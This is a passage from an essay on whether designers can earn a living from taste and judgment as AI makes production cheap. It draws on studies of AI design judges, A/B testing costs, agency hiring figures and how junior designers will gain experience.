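Many designers expect to make a living from taste and judgment once production is cheap. This is plausible. *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), a paper on design education, points out that AI can produce many ideas quickly, so people increasingly have to decide which to develop and which to discard. D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* also treats human judgment as what separates excellent work from competent work. That report is based on interviews with 197 creative leaders and was sponsored by the studio business of the picture company Shutterstock.

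The AI judges that Zhu and colleagues tested performed near chance, and larger models did no better, which supports this view. But the poor results were partly due to a fairly basic fault. When the researchers swapped the order of two pictures, the models chose the same position instead of the same picture in 44% to 87% of cases. When they chose the same picture both times, they agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. Fixing this fault could therefore make the judges noticeably better.

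Disagreement among the designers also limits the argument. The five designers split three to two in 47% of pairs, and they agreed more on whether the requested text was correct than on whether the colours worked well together. Many design decisions may have no correct answer that only an expert can identify, so a client who pays for a designer's taste may be paying for one reasonable preference among several.

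Software can already predict some people's preferences quite well. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to interview people and then predicts how they will rate pictures. For 22 of 30 people, it predicted ratings more accurately than the best of five human predictors. Predicting whether someone will like a picture is easier than choosing a logo for their company, but a designer who presents three concepts to a client has to make a similar guess.

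When a design has a measurable goal, a client can test it on real customers instead of trusting anyone's taste. An A/B test randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts how many buy or sign up. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) asked people and AI to predict the results of such tests from screenshots. It measures agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

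Fifteen experts agreed fairly well (0.53) but predicted the winners no better than chance. If experts share wrong ideas about what makes people buy, their agreement isn't much of a reason to trust them. An AI judge scored 0.14 on 330 tests and 0.11 on those with statistically reliable winners, though the second score could be luck. A more expensive model was no better. Squoosh, where Dooskin works, sells AI predictions of this kind, so it had little incentive to exaggerate these failures.

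Real tests need a lot of visitors, however. A common rule of thumb is:

Visitors per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here, p is the share of visitors who now do what the client wants, and d is the improvement the client wants to detect. Suppose 3% of the clinic's website visitors book an appointment, and the owner wants to know whether a new design raises that to 4%. The test needs 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² = 4,656 visitors per version, or 9,312 in all. With 1,000 visitors a month, the clinic would need more than nine months. An online shop with 10,000 visitors a day could collect enough in a day, though it should run the test for at least a week because weekend customers may behave differently.

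Testing can replace judgment for large shops' pages and advertisements, but rarely for a small firm's website. It is also unsuitable for most logos, because a company can't expect customers to remember a logo that keeps changing. Simulated audiences would be quicker, but *FocusGen* leaves open whether its simulated people respond as real ones would. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that written descriptions of people rarely make AI models answer questions about pictures as those people would.

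A client satisfied with adequate work may not need expert judgment. Clients who accept "AI mid" posts have chosen adequate work, and even the five academics in the cereal study said they had settled for passable work. D&AD's chief executive, David Patton, argues that AI now makes polished but generic work the default, so the hard part is telling competent work from excellent work. He may be right, but clients have little reason to pay for excellent work if neither they nor their customers can see the difference.

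Judgment also takes few billable hours. In the worked example of a logo project with AI, selecting and presenting the concepts took 1.5 of the 16 hours, or $90 at $60 an hour. A designer who did only that part would have to charge $640 an hour to earn the $960 that the whole project brings in. D&AD reports that the most successful agencies charge for the decision and the rights in the work, not for delivery. It also found that 70% of agencies hadn't changed their prices, even though AI had made the work faster. D&AD concludes that clients have received the benefit, but at an unchanged price they benefit only if they get the work sooner or get more of it.

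Taste is likely to remain valuable to some designers, especially those who make lasting brands for clients who care about the result. People who now earn money by making simple, competent designs can be much less sure of making a living from taste.

### Where future senior designers will learn

Designers usually develop judgment by doing a lot of ordinary production work. Creative Boom quotes D&AD's report on how young designers learned from first drafts, layouts and mock-ups: "The repetition was the curriculum." One participant in the cereal study used AI to make mood boards, a competitor analysis and audience profiles in about 15 minutes, which the participant said would normally take an intern a day. The agency saves nearly a day's wages, but the intern doesn't learn how to study a market.

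Young people already make up a smaller share of agency staff than they did a few years ago. Creative Boom cites the IPA's census, in which people aged 25 and under made up 11.8% of staff at British member agencies, down from 17.4% three years earlier. In the US, people aged 20 to 24 held 6.5% of advertising and public relations jobs in 2024, down from 10.5% five years earlier. These figures cover all agency staff, not just designers, and only 8% of British agencies directly blamed AI for job cuts. Some of the American decline must have had other causes, since the period began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

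The remaining junior jobs may be harder to get. The University of the Arts London cites a finding that entry-level jobs with high exposure to AI are seven times more likely to require skills once expected of senior staff, such as leadership. Applicants can meet these requirements only if someone has already given them the chance to gain that experience.

Freelancers are in a weaker position because they mostly learn through paid work. Rajpal argues that clients increasingly make the first version with AI and pay a freelancer less to correct it. Many translators already repair machine translations at a discount, even though finding a mistake in fluent text can take more care than translating from scratch. As the software improves, clients also need fewer repairs, and someone who has spent years correcting AI-made logos may not have learned to design one. Rajpal's paper is a prediction based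 partly on interviews that are still under way, but it fits the growing number of requests on Upwork to repair AI output.

AI could reduce junior designers' production work without making their training worse. Resizing banners repeatedly teaches them very little, and they could spend more time with clients instead. D&AD recommends redesigning junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. But nobody seems to have shown yet that people can learn to judge designs well without making many of their own.

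A studio could also keep some handwork purely as training. Suppose a junior who costs $30 an hour designs ten logos a year without AI. At six extra hours per logo, as in the worked project, this takes 60 extra hours and costs the studio $1,800 a year. That is a small part of a salary, but the junior may later take the skills to a competitor that spent nothing on training. Each studio therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and freelancers have to pay for their own.

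Any resulting shortage of experienced designers would probably appear in the early 2030s. Whether clients notice depends on how much difficult work still needs a person by then. AI agents may improve quickly enough to take over senior designers' work before the missing juniors would have been ready to do it.
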